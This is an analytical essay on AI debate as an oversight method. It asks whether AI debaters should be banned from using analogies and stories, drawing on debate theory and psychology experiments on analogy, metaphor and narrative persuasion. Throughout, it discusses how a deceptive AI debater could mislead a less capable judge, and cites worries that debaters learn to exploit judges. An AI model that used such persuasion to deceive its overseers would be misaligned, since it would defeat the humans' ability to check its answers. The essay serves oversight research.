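# How misleading analogies and narratives lead audiences to false conclusions, and whether AI debaters should be barred from using them

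## AI debate and the case for banning analogies and stories

An analogy applies a conclusion from a familiar case, the source, to the case under discussion, the target. A story, or narrative, describes causally connected events involving agents with aims. Teachers, lawyers and scientists often use both because an apt comparison or a well-chosen case can clarify a difficult point in a sentence or two. Both can also mislead. An analogy is false when the shared features do not support the conclusion or a relevant difference defeats it, but an audience may accept the conclusion anyway. A story about one patient who recovered may persuade people that a treatment works, though it gives almost no information about how most patients fare.

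Psychologists and legal scholars have long studied how analogies and stories can lead people to false conclusions. The same problem now arises in AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a less capable judge, human or AI, decides between them. The method is useful only if true answers tend to win. If analogies and stories help debaters win with false answers, designers could bar debaters from using them.

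### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method to address a weakness in how developers train AI systems. In much of this training, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. This works while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. But someone who cannot follow a proof of several thousand pages cannot judge it, and a system trained on that person's approval may learn to write proofs that merely look right. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems on such tasks scalable oversight.

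In a debate, both AI systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can. Usually both are copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as game-playing programs have done in Go. Once training is over, a user can take the system's opening answer and skip the argument. (Some AI research uses "debate" for a different procedure, in which several models discuss a problem and vote; Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, separate the two. Only debate before a judge matters here.)

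Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. Everything the two could have said, including arguments about beaches and air fares, forms a tree far too large to show anyone, and the debate follows a single path through it. But each debater chooses the statements it expects to work best, so with strong debaters the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who could not choose a good move in Go can still count the score after two masters play.

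### Why the true answer is supposed to win

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater with a false answer has to keep it consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Under the intended rules, exposing a flaw in one argument is enough to win, even if the other side gave several.

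Counting prime numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose Alice misstates how many primes there are below a very large number, and must also state how many lie in each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check for primality. More generally, Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations (polynomial time) could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks proposed answers, with no opponent to help, can settle problems in NP, where each correct answer has a short proof.

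That theorem assumes a judge who is slow but never makes mistakes, and the whole dispute about analogies and stories arises because real judges do make them.

Their one experiment used images instead of language. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, with one committed to the true label and the other to a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to a simple image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier picked the true label 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels it saw, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were random. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, yet the liar still won about one game in nine by choosing which true pixels to show. So even a rule that confined debaters to verified facts, which is far stricter than any ban on stories, would leave some room to mislead.

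The debaters can choose their own answers and may agree, but experimenters usually assign the sides so that one system must defend an answer known to be false. A debater is called honest if it argues for the true answer and deceptive if it argues for a false one, whether it chose that answer or was assigned it.

### The objection that persuasion need not track truth

Training rewards a debater for convincing the judge, which is different from being right. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this difference and concede that training a superhuman system to convince people sounds dangerous. They hope that at the end of training "convincing" will mean bringing out subtle counterpoints rather than "misleading salesmanship". They do not simply reward honesty, because nobody has a definition of it that a training process could apply in advance, and because two debaters who both benefited from appearing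 honest could agree on a lie. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), an announcement for general readers, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury and allows that people might be poor judges who believe whatever they want to believe.

How much harm misleading analogies and stories do in a debate depends on the judge and the subject. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. They argue that it helps a biased judge reach better answers if the judge gives way when someone points the bias out, but that a judge who enjoys having a bias confirmed will train debaters to confirm it. They suspect that a threshold of ability separates these outcomes, and do not claim to know which side people fall on. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, contrast a game of Go, where the rules settle who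 won, with a question such as which of two immigration policies is better for society, where a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

Adding more judges and taking a majority vote cancels much of the error if judges err at random, but not if a good story misleads most of them in the same way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites theoretical work in which judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, though a more diverse jury may reduce the risk.

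The worry persists in recent work on debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to argue that an AI system is safe. One assumption they list is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them somehow.

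One such measure would be to restrict analogies and stories. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to ban them outright, so a ban is an option to assess rather than a position anyone is known to hold. Irving and Askell come closest, asking social scientists whether people judge better when debaters keep to calm, factual statements. If so, designers could hold AI debaters to that style, but Irving and Askell add that the reverse might be true. By contrast, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, told their AI debaters to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and to put winning ahead of absolute honesty.

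### Four premises

The case for a ban needs something like the following.

1. Analogies and stories change beliefs independently of the evidence.
2. They help the false side more than the true side.
3. An opponent's rebuttal does not remove that advantage.
4. A ban can be defined and enforced, and it costs honest debaters less than it costs deceptive ones.

Premise 1 depends heavily on the word "independently". Suppose Bob, in the holiday debate, drops the point about expedited service and instead tells a story about a couple whose passports arrived on the morning of their flight. If the judge now thinks Bali is feasible, the story has changed the judge's belief by offering a single case that can't be checked. But a judge can also learn something from an analogy that draws attention to a consideration they had overlooked. To attribute a change in belief to the use of an analogy or story,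 an experimenter has to hold the strength of the argument fixed.

A device that persuades without evidence does not necessarily help liars more than honest speakers. Scott Alexander's essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), which is about political persuasion, not AI, calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, it is stronger in the hands of whoever is right. He counts narrative and rhetoric as symmetric, meaning they work equally well for either side. A health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos and whose cure came from research the company paid for. Alexander expects the two films to be equally convincing. Premise 2 is a stronger claim, since it implies that the tobacco company gains more from film than the health institute does.

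Analogies and stories may help dishonest debaters more than honest ones, because a debater who lacks evidence has more need of a substitute for it, and one who is free to invent events can shape them to suit the conclusion. But invented events have to fit the facts that both sides know, and the opponent will be looking for inconsistencies. True answers are also often more complicated than false ones. If a false claim takes a sentence and its correction takes a page, a good analogy may be the honest debater's only way to shorten the correction to a paragraph.

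AI debate differs from advertising because every misleading story meets an opponent with an incentive to rebut it. Irving and colleagues foresaw one way this could fail. If Bob makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may go on believing the convincing one. Debate theorists have concentrated on a different failure, the obfuscated argument, whose flaw is too hard to find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as a dishonest argument that one debater can produce efficiently and the other cannot efficiently refute. With a story, the opponent may find the flaw at once, explain it clearly and still lose because the judge remains moved. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that other devices (anchoring, fallacies, jargon and sheer length) shifted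 human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them. However, the study left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation.

Premise 4 contains two claims, one about whether a ban can be enforced and one about what honest debaters would lose under it. Kovařík and Carey point out that a program can stop a debater from repeating a string of words, but only a judge can stop it from making an old point in new words. A ban on analogies would also need a judge to enforce it, so unless designers bring in a third party, enforcement would fall to the person whose susceptibility was the reason for the ban. The ban would also prevent honest debaters from explaining ideas the way Irving and colleagues explain their own proposal. They compare debate to Go, to the courtroom and to a hierarchy of complexity classes, and they say of the last comparison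 that the arguments "are analogies only".

### Deceptive advantage and judge accuracy

Premise 2 concerns a device's deceptive advantage, which is how much more the device raises the deceptive debater's chance of winning than the honest debater's. A deceptive advantage does not by itself justify a ban, because a ban takes the device away from both sides. The right test is whether judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the true answer, is higher when neither debater may use the device than when both may.

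An example with invented figures shows how the two can differ. With no stories, the judge is right 70% of the time. Accuracy rises to 76% if only the honest debater tells a story and falls to 60% if only the deceptive debater does. A story therefore helps the honest side by six points and the deceptive side by ten, a deceptive advantage of four points. These figures don't determine the judge's accuracy when both debaters tell stories, and the table gives two possibilities.

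| Invented figures | The two effects add | The honest story also works as a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side tells a story | 70% | 70% |
| Only the honest side does | 76% | 76% |
| Only the deceptive side does | 60% | 60% |
| Both sides do | 66% | 72% |
| Deceptive advantage | 4 points | 4 points |
| Effect of a ban on accuracy | gain of 4 points | loss of 2 points |

In the middle column, a ban raises accuracy from 66% to 70%. In the right-hand column, a ban lowers accuracy from 72% to 70%, because the honest debater's story gives the judge a rival account of the same events and weakens the deceptive one. The deceptive advantage is the same in both columns.

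The relation is general. Let *N*, *H*, *D* and *B* be the accuracy when neither side, only the honest side, only the deceptive side, or both sides use the device. The deceptive advantage is (*N* − *D*) − (*H* − *N*), and the gain from a ban is *N* − *B*. If the effects were additive, *B* would equal *H* + *D* − *N*. The interaction is the amount by which the real *B* exceeds that figure, so the gain from a ban equals the deceptive advantage minus the interaction. In the right-hand column, that is 4 − 6 = −2.

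A device can also have a deceptive advantage without inherently favoring falsehood. Suppose, in a second invented case, that in one debate out of five, chosen at random, the judge ignores the arguments and sides with whoever tells a story, or tosses a coin if both do. In the rest, the judge is right 70% of the time, as before. Accuracy is then 76% if only the honest side tells a story, 56% if only the deceptive side does, and 66% if both do. Storytelling here is symmetric in Alexander's sense, yet its deceptive advantage is eight points and a ban would raise accuracy by four. The deceptive side gains more from it only because that side was already losing more often.

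Experiments in which only one side at a time uses a device can therefore show that the device helps the deceptive side more than the honest side without settling whether a ban would be worthwhile. The figure from Liu and colleagues does not show even that advantage, because it combines debates in which the honest side used the device with debates in which the deceptive side did.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) criticizes the use of judge accuracy as a measure, arguing that because current models are mostly truthful, a judge who simply trusted them would score well without overseeing anything. It proposes measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. The criticism is weaker when an experimenter assigns one debater to the false answer in every debate, because trusting both debaters doesn't tell the judge which answer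 is right.

A harder problem is that debaters would adapt to a ban. Kovařík and Carey rate a debate design by how accurate the winning answers are when both sides play as well as the rules permit. By that standard, *N* has to be measured on debaters that have trained under the ban and found whatever else persuades the judge, not on existing transcripts with the stories removed.

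## How a false analogy changes what people believe

The case for a ban assumes that analogies and stories change beliefs independently of the evidence. This is hard to test for analogies, because a good analogy is itself a kind of evidence. Engineers learn about a bridge from a scale model, and pharmacologists learn about a drug's effect on people from its effect on rats.

### The form of the argument and the tests it must pass

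An argument from analogy runs as follows.

1. The source has features F and G.
2. The target has feature F.
3. So the target probably has feature G.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in rats by blocking a certain enzyme. People have the same enzyme, so the drug will probably lower their blood pressure too. Here F is having the enzyme and G is responding to the drug. If F is instead having two ears, the argument becomes that rats have two ears and respond to the drug, and people have two ears, so people will respond too. This argument has the same form, but it is worthless because ears have nothing to do with blood pressure.

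The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), explained the difference by separating the likeness between source and target from the connections, usually causal, among the features within each. Likeness supports a conclusion only if F is connected to G in the source. Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), asks the arguer to state that connection, to have some reason to think it could hold in the target, and to know of no difference that would break it. Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument, listed questions for critics: Are the two cases alike? Does G hold in the source? Does some difference undermine the comparison? Is another case just as similar but without G?

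These questions can be hard to answer. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, quote President Truman's address to Congress in July 1950, when North Korea had just attacked South Korea and he wanted to send troops. Truman said the lesson of the 1930s was to meet aggression firmly, because appeasement had led to war. A critic using Walton's list would ask whether appeasement really caused the Second World War, whether the North's backers had aims like Hitler's, and whether concessions had ever ended a similar crisis. Nobody in 1950 could check Truman's conclusion, because it was a prediction. Ghilani and colleagues point out that such a prediction assumes the two events share a causal structure.

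A false analogy fails one of these tests outright. In a weak analogy, the shared features are relevant but support the conclusion only slightly, and the speaker claims more support than they give. People also use analogies to explain things without arguing from them. When a biology teacher compares the heart to a pump, her claims about the heart rest on anatomy, so a flaw in the comparison doesn't undermine them. A metaphor such as "crime is a virus" describes one thing in terms of another and need not contain an argument. But an explanation or a metaphor can lead listeners to conclusions that the speaker never argued for, and much of the experimental evidence concerns such conclusions.

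### How people carry a conclusion from source to target

The best-known psychological account of analogy is Dedre Gentner's theory of structure mapping. *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of*, an overview of the field, divides analogical reasoning into aligning the two cases, projecting inferences from one to the other, and evaluating the result.

*Constraints on Analogical Inference* (Markman, 1997) illustrates the process by comparing the atom to the solar system. People match the nucleus with the sun, even though the sun is huge and hot, because each has something revolving around it. In Gentner's theory, each element gets at most one partner and matched relations must have matched participants, so the electrons must correspond to the planets. People who know that gravity holds the planets in orbit may then complete the pattern by inferring that gravity also holds the electrons in place.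 That inference is false, because the attraction is electrical, even though the matches it was based on were sound.

If people copied everything they knew about the source of an analogy, most of their inferences would be false. Markman imagines an English department whose staff won research grants and therefore hired assistants. People who learn that the computer science staff also won grants might reasonably infer that those staff hired assistants too. The English staff may also read a lot of Chaucer, but nothing connects Chaucer to the grants, so people tend not to infer that the computer science staff read him. Psychologists call this preference for connected facts systematicity.

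In an experiment by Clement and Gentner that Markman describes, people read about creatures that fed on minerals through their underbellies, and about robots that gathered data with probes. Two things could stop the creatures from using their underbellies: they might exhaust the minerals in one spot, or they might adapt to one kind of rock and be unable to feed on another. The robots had exhausted the data in one area, which matched the first cause but not the second. When readers were asked for one new prediction about the robots, 53% gave the consequence connected to the matching cause, and 22% gave the one connected to the other cause. In a control group, only 18% of predictions were one of these two.

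So people do apply something like Hesse's requirement, which should protect them from arguments as bad as the one about ears. It protects them less when the causal link is real in the source but missing in the target, as with gravity in the atom. They could still catch the error when they evaluate the inference, and the comparison may even help them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* entry, once people have aligned two cases, they tend to notice differences between parts that play the same role. But readers can't notice this difference if they don't know what holds an electron in place, and the judge in an AI debate may well lack that kind of knowledge.

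### Electricity as flowing water or a moving crowd

An analogy can be sound for one question and misleading for another. Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner showed this in 1983 with two common analogies for an electric circuit. In the first, current is water flowing through pipes, a battery is a raised reservoir, and a resistor, which impedes current, is an obstruction in the pipe. In the second, current is a crowd moving through corridors and a resistor is a narrow gate.

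The table shows the answer that each picture tends to suggest when an identical component is added to a circuit with one battery and one resistor.

| Component added | Actual effect on total current | Water picture | Crowd picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second battery, end to end | Doubles | Right: stacking the reservoirs doubles the pressure | Little guidance |
| Second battery, side by side | No change | Right: the water stands no higher | Little guidance |
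| Second resistor, end to end | Halves | Right: more obstruction | Right: everyone must pass two gates |
| Second resistor, side by side | Doubles | Often wrong: two obstructions seem worse than one | Right: two gates admit twice as many people |

Students who thought of electricity as water did better on the battery problems, and students who thought of it as a crowd did better on the resistor problems. When the Gentners taught these analogies to new students, the crowd analogy again helped with resistors, but the water analogy did not give the expected advantage on batteries, apparently because many students misunderstood water pressure too.

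The water analogy gives the right answer about side-by-side resistors when applied correctly, since two narrow pipes carry more water than one. People go wrong because they think of a resistor only as an obstacle. In a debate about that circuit, a deceptive debater could encourage this mistake without saying anything false about water, much as the liar in Irving and colleagues' image experiment encouraged mistakes using true pixels. The honest debater could correct it by switching to the crowd analogy, if one analogy can undo another.

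Whether an analogy is false depends on the conclusion it is used to support, so nobody could list false analogies in advance.

### Readers who remember inferences as facts

Psychologists have found that readers sometimes draw the inference an analogy suggests without noticing, and later remember it as something they read. Blanchette and Dunbar (1999), in *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences*, gave 48 students a text about a political dispute over either legalizing marijuana or publicly funding sports stadiums. For half the students, the marijuana text ended by comparing the situation to Prohibition and describing how criminal organizations took over the production and distribution of alcohol. It did not mention criminal organizations in connection with marijuana. The stadium text ended with an analogy to people who had overcharged for generators during an ice storm in Quebec, where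 the students lived.

A week later, 44 students returned and wrote down everything they could recall. Of those who had read an analogy, 57% included at least one statement about marijuana or stadiums that followed from the analogy but was not in the text, compared with 24% of those who had read no analogy. The comparison group matters because someone can believe that banning marijuana enriches criminals without having heard of Prohibition.

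The effect appeared only among students who read a long text of about three pages, with arguments on both sides. Nine of the 12 who read the long text with an analogy "recalled" an inference, though only two of them mentioned the analogy. Among the 11 who read a single paragraph plus the analogy, four recalled an inference and seven mentioned the analogy. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is worrying for AI debate, because a debate transcript is usually more like three dense pages than one paragraph, and a judge who has forgotten where an idea came from can't go back and question the analogy.

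Blanchette and Dunbar (2002), in *Representational Change and Analogy*, followed this with four experiments using a recognition test, in which people see a list of sentences and pick out those they have read before. People who had read an analogy mistook its inferences for part of the original description. This happened after different delays, with unfamiliar topics, and when the source and target had little surface similarity. Reading times suggested that people drew the inferences while reading about the source rather than during the test.

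In all these texts, someone had told the readers that the two cases were comparable. Psychologists at Northwestern University instead gave 20 students nine short stories and told them only that questions would follow. In one story, a rich widow died in suspicious circumstances, and her niece either flew in when she heard the news or mysteriously left town. In a later story, a rich man died, and his nephew "immediately bought a ticket and flew to Rio de Janeiro", with no indication of whether he was arriving or fleeing. Students who had read about the fleeing niece tended to remember reading that the nephew had fled. Across the stories, students said they had read a statement 72.5% of the time when it fitted the earlier story and 25% when it did not. Most had noticed that some stories were similar, but 80% said every story was understandable on its own.

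The same psychologists ran a second experiment to test whether the earlier story had simply put an idea, such as fleeing, into readers' heads. Each earlier story now contained both possible ideas, but only one was in the position that matched the gap in the later story. Readers accepted the idea from the matching position 58% of the time and the other idea 31% of the time, even though the other appeared three times and the matching one only once. A third experiment tested whether students had merely confused two stories during the test. The psychologists added a sentence that made clear the nephew had fled, and timed students as they read it. Across the stories, students took about a third longer to read such a sentence when it contradicted what the earlier story implied, so they had evidently formed an expectation by then.

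An analogy seems to affect readers' memory of a text even when they have no sympathy with what it implies. In two other experiments, participants read a passage about the role and status of gay people in society, and half then read an analogy with the historical persecution of left-handed people. Those who read the analogy were more likely to misremember its inferences as statements in the passage, whatever their earlier attitudes towards gay people. Participants with more positive attitudes did, however, rate the analogy as sounder.

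### Irrelevant likenesses and the lessons of history

Unlike those experiments, Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) used comparisons chosen for being irrelevant. Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, some of whose descriptions compared them with a current professional in the same position. The comparison gave no useful information about ability, but both groups of experts rated the players higher when it was included.

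Gilovich then gave 42 political science students a hypothetical international crisis. Some read details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others read details that recalled Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats. How refugees travel has no bearing on whether a country should intervene, yet the details influenced what the students recommended. This is good evidence that an irrelevant similarity can affect people's judgment. The samples were small, however, and Gilovich included the similarities in the descriptions without arguing from them. No opponent pointed them out to the students, whereas a debater has to compare a crisis to Munich openly.

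Ghilani and colleagues tested how much an explicit lesson from history affects predictions about real events. In their first two studies, participants read that either harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich in 1938 had helped to cause the Second World War. They then read a news story, which they believed was unrelated, describing American policy in the nuclear negotiations with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory. If participants applied the lesson, those who had read about Munich should have expected a conciliatory policy to turn out worse than an uncompromising one, and those who had read about Versailles should have expected the opposite.

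On average, neither the 132 Belgian students in the first study nor the 392 British participants in the second reliably leaned towards the analogy's lesson. People who knew less about current affairs did lean towards it, while the better-informed British participants leaned against it. In the British sample, neither tendency was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

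The third study came closer to isolating false lessons. All 361 participants read about American strikes on Al-Qaeda in 1998. Some then read invented news reports that the strikes had provoked the attacks of September 11, 2001, and others read conflicting reports, also invented, that the strikes had prevented something worse. Which account participants read affected how successful they expected a current campaign against the Islamic State to be, but not how likely they thought a terrorist attack was.

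Ghilani and colleagues pooled their four studies and estimated that a lesson shifted predictions by 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect. Among less knowledgeable participants the shift was 0.24, which is still modest but more relevant to the judge in an AI debate. The finding that students recalled more inferences after reading a longer text need not contradict this, because someone who has just read three unfamiliar pages may still lack the settled knowledge to dismiss a bad comparison.

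*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports larger effects from three preregistered experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about a future crisis, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the president's response. In some versions, the president justified it with a historical analogy. Confidence that the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with the analogy than with no justification.

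That comparison can't show whether people respond to the analogy itself or to being given a reason. The third experiment is more informative because it included a president who cited gut instinct and one who cited government experts. Both made the claim the Munich analogy implied, that China had expansionist goals and would probably make further conquests. The analogy was more convincing than instinct but no more convincing than the experts. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), adds that appeals to experts work in much the same way as analogies.

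Two of the president's analogies, to the Vietnam War and the Philippine–American War, did not significantly raise confidence in his decision to order a limited strike on Iran's nuclear facilities. Blair and colleagues suggest this is because these wars were arguments against trying to overthrow the Iranian government, and so did not directly support the strike. If they are right, the audience was checking, at least roughly, whether the comparison was relevant to the conclusion.

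They also found that analogies improved opinions of the president's competence, intelligence and knowledge of history by 14.2 points, almost twice the increase in the policy's expected chance of success. Analogies may therefore work partly by making the speaker look well informed. This could matter in AI debate even when both debaters are copies of one model, because the judge still has to decide which of them to trust.

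Other research on political argument gives less reason to think analogies are especially powerful. Barnes and Hicks (2022), in *Are Policy Analogies Persuasive?*, studied the popular comparison of government debt to household borrowing, which many commentators credit with making voters accept spending cuts. Blair and colleagues count that study among those that found weak effects or none. Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, compared many arguments for and against British policies and found that rhetorical devices, including metaphor, differed only modestly in average effectiveness.

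An analogy may also influence beliefs that a study doesn't measure. In *Metaphorical Accounting*, participants read the same information about the US federal budget, described as either similar to or different from a household budget. Those who read that it was similar thought a presidential candidate's personal finances more relevant, an effect that a study asking only about spending cuts would have missed.

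### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (2011), a long-disputed study by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, tested whether a single word could change how people wanted to respond to crime. They first asked 28 people how they would deal with a literal virus infecting a city or a literal wild beast preying on it. People wanted to find the source of the virus and prevent its spread, and to hunt the beast down and cage or kill it. Other participants then read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison that described crime as either a beast or a virus. Most favored enforcement, such as more police, over social reform, but the preference was stronger among those who had read "beast". The effect disappeared when the word came at the end of the report, which suggests that the metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next.

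In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same researchers found that participants rarely named the metaphor as an influence, and that it affected even those who could not remember it. Similarly, students in the memory experiments forgot the analogy but kept its conclusion.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. They noticed that the original report contained many other metaphors, such as a city whose "defense systems have weakened", which fit either frame and might have caused the effect. They therefore added a version without those metaphors and one that called crime a "problem". Across four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, neither the word used for crime nor the supporting metaphors made a detectable difference.

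The first three experiments, with about 250 participants each, could easily have missed a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026. By Steen and colleagues' counts, 53% of those who read "beast" ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem". In the two experiments that also measured opinions beforehand, reading any version of the text about crime made people more favorable to enforcement. Telling people that crime was rising apparently had more effect than the choice of metaphor.

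Defenders of the original finding reanalyzed the data from Steen and colleagues and reported framing effects. They also argued that "problem" is a poor control, because replacing a metaphor with a literal word changes the sentence's meaning, vividness and emotional force as well. The *Metaphors We Think With* entry in FORRT's replication atlas lists one successful replication, a German-language study by Christmann and Göhring (2016). The effect may well be real, but if it takes a particular analysis to find it among a thousand people, it is probably small.

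Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also show a small average effect. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard compared metaphorical messages with literal ones and found a correlation of about .07 between using metaphor and attitude change, or roughly a seventh of a standard deviation. An average like that can conceal a few very effective metaphors, and self-play would train a debater to find them.

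Another limitation of the beast and virus experiments is that they don't show whether metaphors lead people to false conclusions. There is no agreed right answer to whether Addison should hire more police or improve its schools, so a shift in which one people prefer shows only that the metaphor influenced them.

### From a changed memory to a changed belief

The memory experiments offer the clearest evidence that analogies affect people without their noticing, but someone who falsely remembers reading a claim may not believe it. A juror can remember a witness saying that the car was red and think the witness was lying. People can also misremember where an idea came from and still be right about the idea. Prohibition did enrich criminals, and the students who "recalled" reading that banning marijuana does the same may have been wrong only about what the text said.

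In their 1999 study, Blanchette and Dunbar measured opinions immediately after the students had read the text. Students who read an analogy did not differ significantly in their opinions from those who did not. Opinions also did not differ between students who later recalled an inference and those who did not. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that the inferences had changed anyone's mind. With 44 students, the first comparison would have missed many real effects, and its reported test statistic corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation.

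Unlike these students, who had to rely on memory, a judge in an AI debate can reread the transcript to check whether a debater said that the nephew fled. But a judge will only check a statement that seems doubtful, and most of the Northwestern students didn't realize they had filled a gap.

The evidence for the first premise is uneven. Gilovich's experiments support it best, because he chose similarities that should have made no difference but did. The results from Blair and colleagues are compatible with a more favorable view of the audience. Munich is one real case in which concessions to an expansionist power failed, so it is some evidence, though not much, about what China might do after taking Taiwan. People who find Munich more convincing than a president's gut feeling are not obviously making a mistake. They may still be giving a single case too much weight, but the experiment did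 not measure how much weight it deserved.

Few studies compare sound and unsound analogies directly. An experiment could do this by using questions with known answers and giving each participant one of four arguments for the same conclusion: a sound analogy, an unsound analogy, or a literal statement of the reasoning behind either. If the unsound analogy persuaded people more than its literal version did, the comparison itself would be making a bad argument more convincing. If only the sound analogy did better than its literal version, analogies would be helping people recognize good arguments, and a ban would remove that help. Independent judges would need to decide which analogies were sound, because the participants who read about left-handed people partly based their ratings of the comparison on what they already thought of its subject.

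## How being absorbed in a story changes beliefs

Unlike an analogy, a story can mislead a judge who doesn't carry a conclusion from one case to another and simply wants to know what happens next. The psychologist Richard Gerrig, in *Experiencing Narrative Worlds* (1993), likened people absorbed in a story to travelers who leave their own world, lose touch with parts of it while they are away, and come back slightly changed.

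Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed this comparison into a theory of persuasion. They define transportation as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feelings all focus on the events of a story. Both true and invented stories can produce it, whether in print, film or speech. They claim that absorbed readers temporarily lose access to facts that contradict the story. This is their most important claim for AI debate, because a judge needs those facts to catch a deceptive debater.

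According to the theory, transportation could change beliefs in three ways. Absorbed readers may counterargue less, raising fewer objections as they read. Vivid imagery may make the events feel like the reader's own experience, and direct experience strongly influences attitudes. Readers may also grow attached to a character and give more weight to what that character believes or goes through.

Bob's story in the holiday debate, about a couple whose passports arrived on the morning of their flight, could work in all three ways. A judge caught up in the suspense may not ask how many other couples missed their flights. A judge who has pictured the courier at the door may think the service is reliable. And a judge who likes the couple may share their feeling that the risk was worth taking.

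Green and Brock add that stories give people few reasons to argue back, because most stories imply their conclusions rather than state them and most people read them for pleasure. Neither is true of an AI debate, where the judge knows that both sides are trying to win.

### Measuring transportation

Green and Brock measure transportation with a 15-statement questionnaire that people fill in after reading. They rate each statement, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", on a seven-point scale. Some statements are scored in reverse, including one about the reader's mind wandering, and four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or objects. Totals range from 15 to 105.

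Thirty-eight students each read one of two versions of a story about a girl at a shopping mall, as a check that the questionnaire was sensitive to the story itself. In one version a man murders her, and in the other a clown blowing bubbles makes her giggle. The average score for transportation, or absorption in the story, was 73.9 for the murder version and 62.3 for the clown version.

One of the 15 statements is that the events in the story "have changed my life", so the questionnaire partly measures the influence it is supposed to explain. It also gives a single score to an experience that changes during the story. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes research in which film viewers paid closest attention at the most suspenseful moments. In another study it reviews, people who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world, which is hard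 to reconcile with the original idea that transported people lose touch with the real world.

### The murder at the mall

Most of Green and Brock's evidence comes from a nine-page account of a real killing, adapted from Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. A student named Joan is at a shopping mall with her little sister, Katie, when a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. Nuland was explaining how the body dies and did not argue for any policy, but a reader might conclude that malls are dangerous, that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, or that the world is unjust.

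In the first experiment, 97 students read the story and answered questions on these subjects. Green and Brock then compared the more transported readers with the less transported ones, and did the same in two later experiments with 69 and 274 students. In the table, higher numbers mean that readers' beliefs were closer to what the story suggests.

| Experiment | Belief that fatal stabbings are common (2 to 16): more transported / less transported | Support for restricting psychiatric patients (0 to 120): more transported / less transported |
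|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 / 10.3 | 95.9 / 87.5 |
| 2 | 11.1 / 10.2 | 88.7 / 85.9 |
| 3 | 11.6 / 10.8 | 97.5 / 94.3 |

The more transported readers held beliefs closer to the story's every time. The gap was about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations for beliefs about stabbings. It was less consistent for beliefs about psychiatric patients, a topic that readers in a pretest had rated as more closely related to the story. In the main analyses, the gap on psychiatric patients was not statistically significant in any single experiment, but it was when Green and Brock pooled all three.

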